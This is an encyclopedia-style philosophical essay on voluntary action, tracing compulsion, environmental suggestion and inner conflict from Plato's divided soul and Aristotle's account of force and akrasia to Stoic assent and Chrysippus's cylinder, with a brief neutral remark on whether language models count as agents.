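# Voluntary action: compulsion, environmental suggestion and the divided mind

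## What it means to call an act voluntary

A voluntary act is, in the broadest sense, something a person does of their own accord, rather than something that happens to them or that someone else makes them do. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists all rely on the idea, largely because responsibility depends on it. People tend to blame and punish one another for what they did voluntarily, and to excuse the rest. Writers differ in how narrowly they use the word. Some exclude only acts that another person forces. Others also exclude acts prompted by something in the surroundings, and some reserve the word for acts in which a person resists such prompting.

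### One dish of nuts

Someone on a diet is sitting at a table with a dish of nuts on it. In one version, a neighbour seizes the dieter's hand and pushes it into the dish. In another, the dieter is deep in conversation and eats one nut after another because the dish is there, without deciding to. In the last, the dieter notices the temptation and leaves the nuts alone.

The pushed hand is a *forced act*, a movement whose source is outside the agent (the person acting) and to which the agent contributes nothing. Eating in the middle of the conversation is a *cue-triggered act*, one that an object, word or situation in the surroundings sets off without a decision to do it. Leaving the nuts alone is a *resisting act*, in which a habit or principle already in the agent prevails over a *solicitation*, a pull towards a particular act, in this case from the dish. Holding still can count as an act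 too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* reports that, from the second edition (1694) of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke used "action" to include forbearance, because holding still when someone proposes a walk can also require a determination of the will.

Hardly anyone would call it voluntary when someone else pushes the dieter's hand. Eating the food unforced is harder to classify. A weak standard requires only that nobody forced the movement. By that standard the dieter ate voluntarily, since nobody else moved the hand and a word from across the table would probably have stopped it. A strong standard requires that something in the agent governed the act. By that standard the dieter did not eat voluntarily, because the dish and the appetite determined the act and the resolution to diet played no part. Only refusing the food is voluntary by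 both standards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes four levels of behaviour: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity of the kind a spider shows, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human agents. Absent-mindedly eating nuts falls somewhere in the middle, since the person still picks them up and brings them to the mouth fairly efficiently. Whether something has *agency*, the capacity to act rather than merely be moved, also depends on the criterion. The encyclopedia's entry *Agency* describes a standard conception on which a being has agency if it can act intentionally. Barandiaran and colleagues, discussed in the same entry, require only a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal, and they think that bacteria meet this criterion.

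Some automatic actions meet the strong standard. Much of driving a car consists of habitual responses to the road. Some philosophers explain such skill entirely by dispositions and the direct guidance of the situation, with no inner representation of a goal. Defenders of the standard theory, on which beliefs, desires and intentions cause actions, answer that automatic routines usually serve some longer-term aim. The driver's automatic gear changes do, since they help to get the car home, but the dieter's automatic eating works against the longer-term aim. The eating therefore fails the strong standard because the dieter's own aims do not govern it, and lack of thought is only sometimes a sign of such a failure.

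### Intentional, conscious, uncoerced, free

Jeremy Bentham had already separated several meanings of "voluntary", and four neighbouring ideas still slide into it.

An *intentional* act is one the agent means to do, and the same act can be intentional under one description but not another. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar means to turn on the light, not to alert the burglar. The dieter may in some thin sense mean to take a nut without meaning to break the diet. For decades the conventional view was that people do voluntarily whatever they do intentionally, but the philosopher John Hyman rejects this. According to a review of his book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his rough definition is that a person does something voluntarily if and only if they do not do it out of ignorance or compulsion.

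Carbonell Palasí (2022), in *Intentional Is Not Voluntary*, uses the example of a woman named Elizabeth to show that a compelled act can be intentional without being voluntary. A charity worker asks her for a donation and threatens to kill someone if she refuses. She plans to hand over the money and does so, so she donates intentionally but not voluntarily. Carbonell Palasí argues that deception can have the same effect. If the charity secretly uses donations to finance child exploitation, Elizabeth does not intentionally finance exploitation, because it never occurs to her that her money could do so. She still donates intentionally, but the donation is not voluntary if someone used false information to manipulate her into making it.

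Bernard Williams offered a rival definition, on which a person does something voluntarily if they do it intentionally and in a normal state of mind. Queloz (2021), in *The essential superficiality of the voluntary and the moralization of psychology*, reconstructs and defends this definition, using Williams's examples from Homer. Telemachus fails the first condition because he leaves a storeroom door ajar without meaning to, and the enemy gets at the weapons inside. Agamemnon means to seize Briseis from Achilles, but he fails the second condition because, as he later says, the gods had clouded his wits. Taken literally, Williams's definition implies that Elizabeth acts voluntarily under threat, provided that fear has not destroyed her ability to deliberate, whereas on Hyman's definition she does not. Hyman treats voluntariness as an ethical notion that marks when a person has an excuse. Williams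 builds it from distinctions that people need in order to know what to expect of one another, and Queloz adds that fairness in assigning blame also shapes the concept.

Being conscious of an act is not enough to make it voluntary, and may not be necessary. Locke imagines a man who falls into a river when a bridge breaks under him. The man knows that he is falling and wills not to fall. A practised driver changes gear without attending to it, yet few people would call the gear change involuntary. The standard theory of action does not require agents to consciously think through their reasons. Sleepwalking fails Williams's test because the sleepwalker's state suppresses normal deliberation, not because the sleepwalker lacks consciousness. The act therefore has no regular connection with what the person cares about in the longer run.

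A *coerced* act is one that the agent chooses in order to avoid a threatened harm, unlike a forced act, in which the agent chooses nothing. The literature often uses "coercion" for both. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and says that it invalidates consent and usually removes or lessens blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, Thomas Aquinas classed it as a kind of necessity, in which someone compels a person so that they are "not able to do the contrary". That fits the pushed hand better than it fits Elizabeth, who could have kept her purse shut and suffered terribly. Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) discusses Serena Olsaretti's definition, which doesn't require anyone to make a threat. On her view, an act is non-voluntary if the agent does it because there is no acceptable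 alternative, where what counts as acceptable depends on an objective standard such as well-being. An act can also be uncoerced without being voluntary, as when someone has a convulsion.

Finally, *free* has a sense that belongs to the dispute over determinism, the doctrine that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Locke showed that a person can do something voluntarily without being free to do otherwise. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes, finds himself with a person he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He stays voluntarily, because he wills to stay, but he is not free to leave. Critics object that his will cannot be what keeps him there, since the locked door would have kept him there anyway. The usual reply is that his staying has two causes, his will and the lock.

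This section does not need to settle whether determinism is true. Williams thought that determinism threatens the idea of the voluntary only when philosophers try to "deepen" that idea by making voluntary acts different in kind from other movements and untouched by anything outside the will. Descartes did this when he held that the soul moves the body but that nothing beyond the soul moves the soul. The ordinary idea is much less demanding, and a determinist still needs to distinguish someone who reached out a hand from someone whose hand a neighbour pushed.

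Carbonell Palasí lists three ordinary uses of "voluntary action": activity that is not beyond the agent's control, activity that the agent does not engage in reluctantly, and activity that nobody has coerced or manipulated the agent into. Eating nuts during a conversation is voluntary in all three senses. Anyone who denies that it is fully voluntary is applying a stronger standard that none of these uses captures. That standard requires a positive contribution from the agent, in addition to the absence of obstacles and threats.

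### Attraction and force

That demand runs into two problems, which recur in every period from Plato onwards. The first is how to distinguish being attracted from being forced if every act responds to something outside the person. The absent-minded eater responds to the dish, but the dieter who refuses it also responds to something, perhaps a doctor's warning or having been raised to value restraint.

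An act needs more than an inner cause to be voluntary. A dieter who eats because food attracts him differs from one whose hand is pushed in that his movement starts inside him. Locke's view, for instance, is that an act is voluntary if it is caused by a volition, a command of the mind to do that act. But Donald Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip and be rid of him. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His own mental state has caused exactly the movement he intended, yet he has not done anything. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and requiring that the cause work "in the right way" mostly restates the difficulty. Calling the first dieter active and the second passive doesn't solve it either. Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* argues that being active is not the same as acting voluntarily,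 and his book counts murmuring in one's sleep as action.

Williams accepted that the will is never free of outside influence. He compared a person's history as an agent to a web in which things the will did not produce surround and partly form the things it did. Voluntariness then comes in degrees, which seems right about the nuts, but a criminal court has to answer guilty or not guilty, so someone must still decide how much influence is too much. Teichmann (2014), in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary*, takes up themes from Elizabeth Anscombe and holds that the agent's actual or possible answers to the question "Why?" clarify voluntariness more than causal powers or the ability to do otherwise. This approach sorts the cases involving the dish fairly well. The dieter whose hand was pushed has no reason to give, the absent-minded eater can offer little beyond "they were there", and the one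 who refrained can cite the diet.

### One person or several

The other problem arises inside the agent. When a person has conflicting motives and follows the stronger one, it is unclear whether they have acted or been compelled. A dieter who gives in to a craving may say that the craving was too strong. But if the craving compels the dieter when it is stronger, then the resolution to diet would seem to compel them just as much when it is stronger, and nobody would ever act. Avoiding this conclusion requires holding either that the person acts in both cases or that one of the motives represents the person in a way the other does not.

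Several philosophers have tried to identify a motive that plays the agent's role when desires conflict. David Velleman proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, because an agent cannot disown it. Michael Bratman proposed self-governing policies, such as a diet, which hold a person's identity together over time and settle which desires count as reasons. Alfred Mele thinks the search is misguided. He argues that a desire cannot be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. Someone who acts on a motive they disown still takes part in the act, only in a defective way. If Mele is right, a dieter who gives in to temptation has still acted, and acting on the kind of motive Velleman and Bratman describe is an excellent kind of action, which ordinary action falls short of.

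Resisting acts, unlike the other two kinds, make it tempting to talk of parts. Any struggle when the neighbour pushes the hand is between two people, and the dieter who eats without noticing does not struggle at all. But the person who refuses the nuts is drawn to them and held back at the same moment, and it is natural to suppose that opposite tendencies have separate sources. Locke reasoned along these lines about a man who, under threat, tries to persuade someone while hoping to fail. The man's will and his desire point opposite ways, and since (Locke seems to assume) nobody can will an act and its contrary at once, Locke concluded that willing and desiring must be distinct acts of the mind. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), separated wishing from willing on other grounds. On his account, a person who desires something merely wishes for it if they think it unattainable,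 but wills it if they believe it is in their power.

Locke's argument shows only that one person can have two kinds of mental act, not that the mind contains two parties. A *conflict model* is any account that explains action by competition between two or more systems, parts or motives in one mind. These models range from two desires of the same sort on a single scale to separate sources of motivation. The simplest model fits easily with the Law of Desire, the principle that a person who acts intentionally does what they most want among the things they believe themselves free to do. The refusal alone does not show which model is correct.

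A *habit*, which is a disposition built up by repetition, can support either side of the conflict. The dieter may have a habit of reaching for whatever is on the table, formed over years of parties, and also a habit of passing it by, formed over months of dieting. Once passing it by has become automatic, the refusal starts to resemble a cue-triggered act, because the sight of the dish sets off the restraint. An act therefore meets the strong standard only if the inner disposition that wins is also the agent's own, and it is hard to say what makes it so. One proposal counts only the dispositions that a person acquired voluntarily, but Queloz objects that this presupposes that people have full control over the characters they come to have.

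The question now arises for artificial systems because of language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions and keep to certain principles. Their surroundings also suggest particular acts, and they sometimes follow their trained principles instead. Whether this amounts to agency depends on the criterion. If it is enough that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour well, there is no obvious obstacle to calling language models agents. Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents but exclude artificial systems, because they also require an agent to maintain itself by metabolism.

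## Plato and Aristotle: force, attraction and the parts of the soul

The best-known ancient argument that the mind has parts begins with someone who is thirsty and refuses to drink. It comes from Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), where Socrates and his companion Glaucon are trying to define justice. They have already described a just city, in which money-makers, soldiers and rulers each do their own work, and Socrates asks whether one person's soul contains the same three kinds. Plato's pupil Aristotle kept the division between reason and desire but argued that it excuses no one, because people act voluntarily whether they give in to a desire or resist it.

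### The thirsty man who refuses to drink

Socrates approaches the question of whether the soul has parts through the phrase "master of himself". He says the phrase is absurd if taken literally, because anyone who is master of himself is also subject to himself. He suggests people use it to mean that a better part of the soul controls a worse part. He still has to find out whether people learn with one part, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or do each of these with the whole soul.

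Socrates' argument rests on the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time. He tests it on two apparent exceptions. A man may stand still while he moves his hands and head, but then one part of him is at rest and another part moves. A spinning top seems to stand still and move as a whole, but it stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference. He and Glaucon adopt the principle as a hypothesis and agree to give up everything that follows from it if it turns out to be false.

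Socrates next classes assent and dissent as opposites, along with reaching for a thing and pushing it away. To be thirsty is to reach for drink. He adds that thirst in itself is a desire only for drink, not for hot or cold drink, a lot or a little, or good drink. He expects the objection that everybody desires good things, so thirst must be a desire for good drink. His argument requires that thirst contain no judgement that drinking would be good, because otherwise a thirsty person who refused to drink would merely hold two opinions about what is best. In his notes to Plato, Shorey says that this does not retract Plato's doctrine that everyone really wills the good. It only treats the desire for good as something added to plain thirst.

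Glaucon agrees that many people are often thirsty but refuse to drink. Something in them tells them to drink and something forbids it. By the principle, these must be different things, just as an archer pushes the bow away with one hand and draws it with the other. Socrates says the prohibition, when it arises, comes from reasoning, and the pull comes from "affections and diseases". He calls the first the rational part of the soul and the second the appetitive part.

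That leaves anger, or high spirit (*thumos* in Greek). Glaucon guesses that it belongs with the appetites. Socrates answers with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from the port of Piraeus when he noticed corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look but also felt disgust. He resisted for a while and covered his head, but the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to take their fill. Socrates concludes that anger can fight against desire, so it is not a form of appetite. It is not reason either, since children are full of rage from birth and acquire reason late, if at all, and animals get angry too. He also cites a line of Homer in which Odysseus strikes his breast and rebukes his heart. The soul therefore has three parts: reason, which ought to rule; appetite; and spirit, which naturally helps reason unless a bad upbringing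 has corrupted it.

### Whether conflict requires parts

The principle about opposites is too weak to prove that the soul has parts. Nobody can drink and refrain from drinking at once, but thirst is only a tendency to drink, and one undivided thing can have opposite tendencies. For example, two people can pull a cart in opposite directions without the cart being divided. Plato could reply that the cart is only pulled, whereas the thirsty man does the pulling himself, and that pulling both ways requires two sources, as the archer needs two hands. But one archer uses both hands to carry out a single intention.

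The spinning top raises a further difficulty. Socrates saves the principle there by distinguishing two respects, the top's axis and its circumference, which are not separable parts. The same treatment would work for the thirsty man. He wants the water as something that would quench his thirst and refuses it as something his doctor has forbidden. He can regard the water in both ways without needing a separate part of the soul for each.

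If every opposition between desires showed a division in the soul, the soul would have many more than three parts. A seasick passenger may be parched and also revolted by the thought of swallowing anything, without having reasoned about it. Both the thirst and the revulsion seem to come from appetite, so the appetitive part would itself have to be divided. Aristotle holds in *Nicomachean Ethics* that appetite can be contrary to choice but not to appetite. This would protect Plato's argument if it were true, but the passenger's case is a reason to doubt it.

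The evidence that spirit is a separate part of the soul is uneven. Leontius shows that people can be angry at their own desires, but disgust and curiosity might conflict in the same way within a single faculty. Socrates also says that he and Glaucon have never known spirit to side with the desires once reason has forbidden something. Shorey says this is an exaggeration if taken literally, and that Plato would not accept the psychology of Euripides's Medea, who knows that what she is about to do is evil and says that her *thumos* is stronger than her deliberations. The argument about children is better because it does not depend on conflict. If children feel anger years before they can reason, then anger and reason are different capacities, though this does not show that they are separate agents.

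Plato may not have meant the parts so literally. Shorey thinks that whether the mind's faculties are distinct entities is more a matter of "rhetoric, poetry, and point of view" than of strict science, and that Plato stresses the division in some dialogues and the unity in others. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* (trans. H. Rackham, 1981) that it makes no difference to ethics whether the soul is divisible or is undivided but has different capacities, as a curve has a concave and a convex side that nobody can separate. The Stoics later denied that the soul has such parts.

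### Wind, cargo and a tyrant's threat

Plato describes the desire as overpowering Leontius. If that were literally true, Leontius might have an excuse, depending on what counts as force. Aristotle defines force at the start of Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that people praise and blame what is voluntary and pardon or pity what is involuntary, so lawmakers need the distinction too. Acts done through compulsion or ignorance are involuntary. An act is compulsory if its moving principle is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when someone is carried away by a wind or by men who have him in their power.

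This is the forced act, as when the neighbour pushes the dieter's hand. It is less clear how much the victim can be doing. On one reading, a man whom the wind throws through a window does not act at all. On Müller's reading of the captors example, in *Aristotle on Agency and Responsibility in the Eudemian Ethics* (2015), the man still does something, because he follows his captors, but they determine what he does by leaving him no choice.

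Aristotle then turns to acts that people do from fear of something worse. One example is a crew that throws cargo overboard in a storm. Another is a man who obeys a tyrant's order to do something shameful because the tyrant holds his parents and children and will kill them if he refuses. Only the second case involves coercion by another person, but Aristotle treats the two alike. He calls such acts mixed, though more like voluntary ones. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but any sensible person does so to save himself and the crew. The word "voluntary" applies to the particular act at the moment of acting, when the person moves his own limbs and has the power not to move them.

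Even if these acts are voluntary, people do not always deserve blame for them. Aristotle thinks people deserve praise if they endure something shameful for a great and noble end, and pardon if they give way to pressure that "overstrains human nature". He also thinks there may be some acts that a person should die rather than commit, and he finds it absurd that Euripides' Alcmaeon claims circumstances forced him to kill his mother.

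In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle is more willing to speak of compulsion in such cases. He first suggests that people who act under threat of flogging, prison or execution act willingly, because they could endure the penalty. He then allows that if the circumstances are not up to them, they act under compulsion in a sense, because they choose the end and not the deed itself. The evil they escape must be greater than the evil they commit. A man who killed someone merely to avoid being grabbed by him would look ridiculous if he pleaded compulsion. So Elizabeth, who donates under threat, acts voluntarily in the circumstances according to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but unwillingly in a sense according to the *Eudemian Ethics*.

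### Whether attractive things compel

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives three replies to anyone who claims that pleasant and noble objects also compel people from outside. If they did, the dish of nuts would force the dieter much as the neighbour does.

If attractive objects compelled people, Aristotle says, every act would be compulsory, because people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. The claim would therefore erase the difference between the hand that a neighbour pushes and the hand that reaches out. The argument does not refute someone who accepts that consequence, or who claims only that a few attractions are irresistible.

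He also says that people act with pain when they are compelled, and with pleasure when they act for something pleasant or noble. This test is unreliable in both directions, because a wind might carry a man where he hoped to go, and a man with a ruinous craving may be miserable while satisfying it.

Aristotle's remaining reply is that it is absurd to blame external things rather than oneself for being "easily caught" by them, and to take credit for noble acts while blaming pleasant objects for base ones. An opponent could avoid the inconsistency by disclaiming responsibility for both kinds of act, but would then have to admit that nobody does anything voluntarily. The phrase "easily caught" suggests a stronger argument. If the same dish of nuts attracts one guest and not another, the difference must lie in the guests. An attraction moves people only through some appetite or value of their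 own, whereas someone carried off by the wind contributes nothing of that kind.

Aristotle holds that acts done from anger or appetite are voluntary. Otherwise, he argues, animals and children would never act voluntarily. People would also have to call their noble acts voluntary and their base ones involuntary, although both have the same cause. He considers the irrational passions no less human than reason. He reserves a stricter term, *choice*, for the deliberate desire for something in one's own power. Children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, and so do adults who act on the spur of the moment.

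By these definitions, the dieter who eats the nuts during a conversation acts voluntarily if he knows what he is eating, but he does not choose to eat them. The dieter who leaves the nuts alone acts by choice and against his appetite. Aristotle therefore recognises something like both the weak and the strong standard for voluntary action, but he uses the word "voluntary" only for the weak one.

### Akrasia and the stone

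*Akrasia* means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Translators call a person who does this "incontinent" or "uncontrolled". In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists akrasia, vice and brutishness as three separate states of character to avoid. Socrates had denied that anyone acts against what they know to be best. Aristotle answers by distinguishing between having knowledge and using it. A person overcome by appetite may know that their diet excludes nuts, but only in the way that someone asleep or drunk knows things, so the knowledge does not guide what they do.

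This explains how akrasia can happen, but not whether it is voluntary. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle shows that two obvious definitions of "voluntary" have implausible consequences. If acting voluntarily means following desire, then the self-controlled person, who does the right thing against desire, acts involuntarily, although right action is supposed to be voluntary. If it means doing what one wishes, then the uncontrolled person acts involuntarily, since nobody wishes for what they think bad, and so does no injustice. People would then become more just by losing their self-control.

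Aristotle begins his account of force with things that have no mind. A stone moves by force when it travels upwards, and fire when it travels downwards, because each goes against its natural impulse. An animal moves by force when something outside it moves it against its own impulse. Other animals live by appetite alone, but adult humans also have reason. Since reason and appetite can conflict, a person can act against an inner impulse even when nobody else is involved.

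This possibility had produced a dispute. Both the self-controlled person and the uncontrolled person seem to act under force. The self-controlled person drags himself away from pleasures he wants and feels pain in doing so, while the uncontrolled person goes against his own reason.

Aristotle first argues from his opponents' assumptions that force is painful and is the opposite of persuasion. The uncontrolled person does what he enjoys, so he hardly seems to act under force. The self-controlled person hardly seems to either, because he acts on considerations that have persuaded him. But Aristotle then finds that both feel pleasure and pain. The self-controlled person suffers in resisting but enjoys the hope of better health, while the uncontrolled person enjoys what he gets but suffers because he expects bad consequences. Di Basilio (2020), in *Aristotle on the voluntariness of self-control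 and the lack of self-control*, infers that Aristotle, in this work, treats pain as neither a condition nor a symptom of involuntary action.

Aristotle's main answer adds a condition that he left out when he described the stone. A thing acts under force only if something external moves or stops it against its own impulse. In his example, A takes hold of B's hand and strikes C with it, while B's will and desire both resist. When a person struggles with himself, nothing external moves him in this way, because both the impulse that wins and the one that loses are his own.

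The detail that B's will and desire *both* resist causes a difficulty. Suppose that the neighbour pushes the dieter's hand into the dish while the dieter craves the nuts but has resolved not to eat them. His will resists, but his desire does not. Susan Sauvé Meyer takes Aristotle to mean that something forces a rational being only if it opposes both. Di Basilio agrees that the text implies this but thinks it goes too far, because making a dieter eat chocolate that he craves would then not count as force. He suggests that force must oppose the person's dominant impulse. The definition in the *Nicomachean Ethics* avoids the problem, since the dieter contributes nothing to the movement, whatever he craves.

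### The part and the whole

Aristotle then explains why people thought that self-control and akrasia involve force. Reason and appetite are separate, he says, and each pushes the other aside. People notice this and apply it to the soul as a whole. He allows them to say that one of the parts acts under compulsion, but holds that the soul as a whole acts voluntarily in both the self-controlled and the uncontrolled person.

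Plato made a similar point about pain in Book V of the *Republic*. When a man hurts his finger, only part of him suffers, yet people say that the man has a pain in his finger. Aristotle in effect treats action the same way, so an act belongs to the person even if it began in one part of him. He can accept everything Plato observed about Leontius and still hold Leontius responsible for looking. He can also answer the worry that if a strong craving compels a person, a strong resolution must too. He agrees that the cases are alike and concludes that neither is compulsion.

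This answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the parts may be no more separate than the two sides of a curve, since the two sides of a curve cannot exert force on each other. If the parts are only capacities, saying that one acts under compulsion means little more than that the person had a desire and did not act on it. If they are separate enough for one to compel the other, the losing part is related to the winning part much as B is to A. Aristotle would then need a further argument to show that the whole person acted and not just the winning part. Philosophers still raise this objection against modern divided-mind accounts.

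Aristotle argues that both reason and desire belong to human beings by nature. Desire is present from birth, and reason develops later, as grey hair does, if nothing stunts a person's growth. The self-controlled person and the person who lacks self-control each act against nature in a way, because each overrides something natural in himself, but without qualification each acts according to nature.

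Scholars disagree about what this contributes. According to Di Basilio, Aristotle's definition of force covers all natural things and implies a requirement that few readers have noticed: a person acts voluntarily only if the impulse they act on is natural to them. On this reading, the remark about grey hair answers an opponent who might grant that a craving is inside the person but call it foreign to them, as Plato came close to doing when he traced the pull of thirst to diseases. Michael Woods, whose commentary Di Basilio disputes, thought that if someone denied that reason or desire is natural, it is not clear that this would cast doubt on whether people act voluntarily.

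Müller distinguishes between what people do as individuals and what they do merely as members of their species. On his reading, an impulse fixed by human nature can compel a rational person to act against his individual impulse without any external force, so an impulse can be natural without being the person's own in the relevant sense. The passage on self-control favours Di Basilio, since Aristotle appeals to nature there to show that both the person who has self-control and the person who lacks it act voluntarily. Müller's reading fits better with what Aristotle says shortly afterwards about pressures that a person's nature cannot bear.

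If every impulse had to be natural, many ordinary acts would not count as voluntary. A taste for gambling, for example, is neither inborn nor a product of normal growth. Aristotle himself says that character comes from habit, which trains people to act in ways that are not innate, whereas a stone thrown upwards ten thousand times will still never rise unforced. The requirement is more plausible if only the general capacity for desire has to be natural, but then it would exclude very little.

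### Love, prophecy and arguments "too strong for us"

Towards the end of the chapter Aristotle mentions several cases that do not fit his answer. He says that many people count love, some kinds of anger and some natural impulses as involuntary, because their power exceeds even nature. In his view, what rests with a person is what his nature can bear. Inspired prophets perform an act of thought, yet people do not say that the prophets' words or deeds rested with them. He also quotes the philosopher Philolaus, who said that "some arguments are too strong for us".

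No one takes hold of the person's hand in any of these cases. If an inner source were enough to make an act voluntary, the lover and the prophet would act voluntarily. The saying of Philolaus extends the problem to reason. Aristotle treated persuasion as the opposite of force a few lines earlier, but now it seems that an argument can be as hard to resist as a passion. He even says that what people do because of desire is not up to them. Without some restriction, this would overturn his verdict on the uncontrolled person, so he presumably means only desires that exceed what a person can bear. His summary sentence is damaged in the surviving text, so it cannot settle the matter.

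Echeñique argues in *Aristotle on Compulsive Affections and the Natural Capacity to Withstand* that Aristotle recognised passions too strong for human nature as an excuse in their own right, which some scholars have been reluctant to accept. An excuse need not make an act involuntary, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle says only that people pardon those who give way to pressure that nobody could withstand. The definition he reaches in the *Eudemian Ethics* is more demanding, since it requires a voluntary act to be done through the person's own agency, not in ignorance, and when it is in his power not to act. An act from a truly unbearable passion is therefore not voluntary under this definition, because the person did not have the power to refrain.

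The two works also differ on the limit, which is what no human being could withstand in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and what the person's own nature can bear in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Someone with unusually little resistance to temptation could claim an excuse under the second wording but not under the first. Aristotle does not explain how to tell a desire that a person could not resist from one that he simply did not resist.

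Aristotle thinks, however, that weak people are sometimes to blame for their weakness. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become unjust or self-indulgent through what they repeatedly do, and that they cannot then stop being so merely by wishing it. He compares them to a man who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, although it was in his power to throw it. Similarly, a dieter who can no longer pass a dish of nuts without eating may be responsible for his condition, because he could have passed the earlier dishes. Aristotle admits that although people control how their character begins to form, they do not know what each act adds to it.

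## From the Stoics to Bentham: assent, habit and three meanings of "voluntary"

Aristotle left it unclear which desires are irresistible. The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, thought this difficulty rested on a mistake, because an attractive object cannot make an adult act unless that person first accepts that things are as they appear. Later writers doubted that this step always occurs, or that it still occurs after years of giving in to desire.

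### The cylinder and the push

The Stoic account of action has three stages. An *impression* is how something appears to a person, for example that the nuts on the table would be good to eat. *Assent* is accepting the impression as true. *Impulse* is the mind's movement towards the thing, and the hand follows it. People can have an impression without assenting to it, as when a straight stick looks bent in water but they don't believe it is. So a dish of nuts may tempt everyone at the table, but only those who assent will reach for it.

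Assent was especially important to the Stoics because they also believed that fate, an unbroken chain of causes, governs everything. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, made their best-known attempt to reconcile assent with fate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus* counts him as a kind of compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do. His books are lost, but Cicero reports the argument in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English.

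Cicero first gives the argument Chrysippus had to answer. If everything happens by fate, everything has an antecedent cause, including desire and the assents and actions that follow from it. But the cause of desire does not lie within us, so neither desire nor anything that follows from it is in our power, and it is unjust to praise, blame, honour or punish anyone. The critics who made this argument place desire before assent, while the Stoics place it after, but the argument works in either order.

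Chrysippus replied that there are two kinds of cause, which he called "perfect and principal" and "auxiliary and proximate". Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving but does not give it the capacity to roll. It rolls because of its shape, just as a whipped top spins because of its own nature. In the same way, an object makes an impression on the mind, but the person's own nature produces the assent. Nobody assents without an impression, so assent always has an antecedent cause. But the impression is only the proximate cause, and Chrysippus thought that fate could supply it without taking assent out of our power.

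On this account, eating absent-mindedly is the dieter's own act. The dish prompts the eating as a push starts a cylinder rolling, but the dieter's appetite, like the cylinder's roundness, explains why it continues. Aristotle had already said that people should blame themselves for being "easily caught", and Chrysippus explains how this can be right even if the dish was a necessary cause of the eating. In a forced act, such as when a neighbour grips someone's hand and moves it, the hand is like a cube that goes only as far as someone shoves it.

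An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a cylinder cannot decline to roll. Chrysippus seems to have accepted the consequence. In Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (trans. John C. Rolfe, 1927), a Roman miscellany that also reports the argument, he says that well-made minds withstand what fate brings with little trouble, while crude and uneducated ones do wrong with hardly any push. He adds that bad characters are fated to do wrong, but he still refuses to let wrongdoers use fate as an excuse. Ferreira reads him as redefining "in our power" so that a person need only be the self-sufficient cause of an act, not its ultimate origin. On this reading, the purpose of punishment also changes from retribution to rehabilitation. Without some such revision the reply fails, because the cylinder does not provide the ultimate origin that some critics want. Cicero thought that Chrysippus had ended up supporting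 necessity against his will.

Plutarch, a Greek essayist and priest who admired Plato, found a different weakness in the Stoic position in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* (Perseids edition). The Stoics held that a wise man who tells someone a falsehood does that person no harm, since the hearer's assent is the hearer's own. Plutarch applies the same reasoning to fate. If fate only supplies impressions, it causes neither false assents nor true ones, so it is not the cause of everything. The example of the wise man also raises a separate problem, because if assent always belongs wholly to the person who gives it, it is hard to explain why a donor deceived by a charity seems not to have given voluntarily.

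A dieter who eats nuts during a conversation does not notice himself assenting to anything, so the Stoics would have to say that he assents without noticing. If they are right, "he assented" means little more than that seeing the nuts led him to eat them and nothing in him stopped it.

### One reason that changes its mind

The Stoics denied that the soul has a separate part for desire or anger. According to Plutarch's *On Moral Virtue* (in the translation hosted by Perseus), they held that a single reason turns first one way and then the other, and that passions such as desire and fear are its mistaken judgements. They thought people believe they feel two things at once because the turns are too quick to notice. Plato had argued that the soul must have parts because one thing cannot do opposites at the same time. If the Stoics were right, his argument fails at its first step, because reason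 alternates between opposites and never does both at once.

Plutarch objects that nobody experiences such a change. A lover who reasons that he must control his love does not stop loving while he reasons, and when passion masters him he still sees plainly that he is making a mistake. Plutarch compares the claim that desire and reason are one thing in alternation to supposing that a hunter and the beast he fights are a single body that turns from one into the other.

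Experience alone cannot settle the matter, just as staring harder at a torch whirled in the dark will not reveal a single flame instead of a ring of fire. The Stoics have more trouble with conflicts that last. Suppose the dieter leaves the table and walks around the garden for ten minutes, wanting the nuts the whole time. If his reason keeps returning to the judgement that he should eat them, he ought at least to slow down or look back. The Stoics could say that each return is too brief to produce an impulse, but a judgement that never affects what he does is hard to count as an assent.

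Plutarch also considers the reply that people are often torn between two opinions about what is expedient, yet no one concludes that they have two faculties of reason. He answers that such conflicts are not painful. Aristotle, Democritus and Chrysippus himself gave up doctrines without pain and even with pleasure, because in pure inquiry the winning opinion cancels the losing one. A passion, however, keeps resisting even when reason defeats it. This contrast is useful but too neat. Choosing between two good jobs can be painful, and Plutarch would have to say that some emotion favoured one of them, which makes his claim difficult to test.

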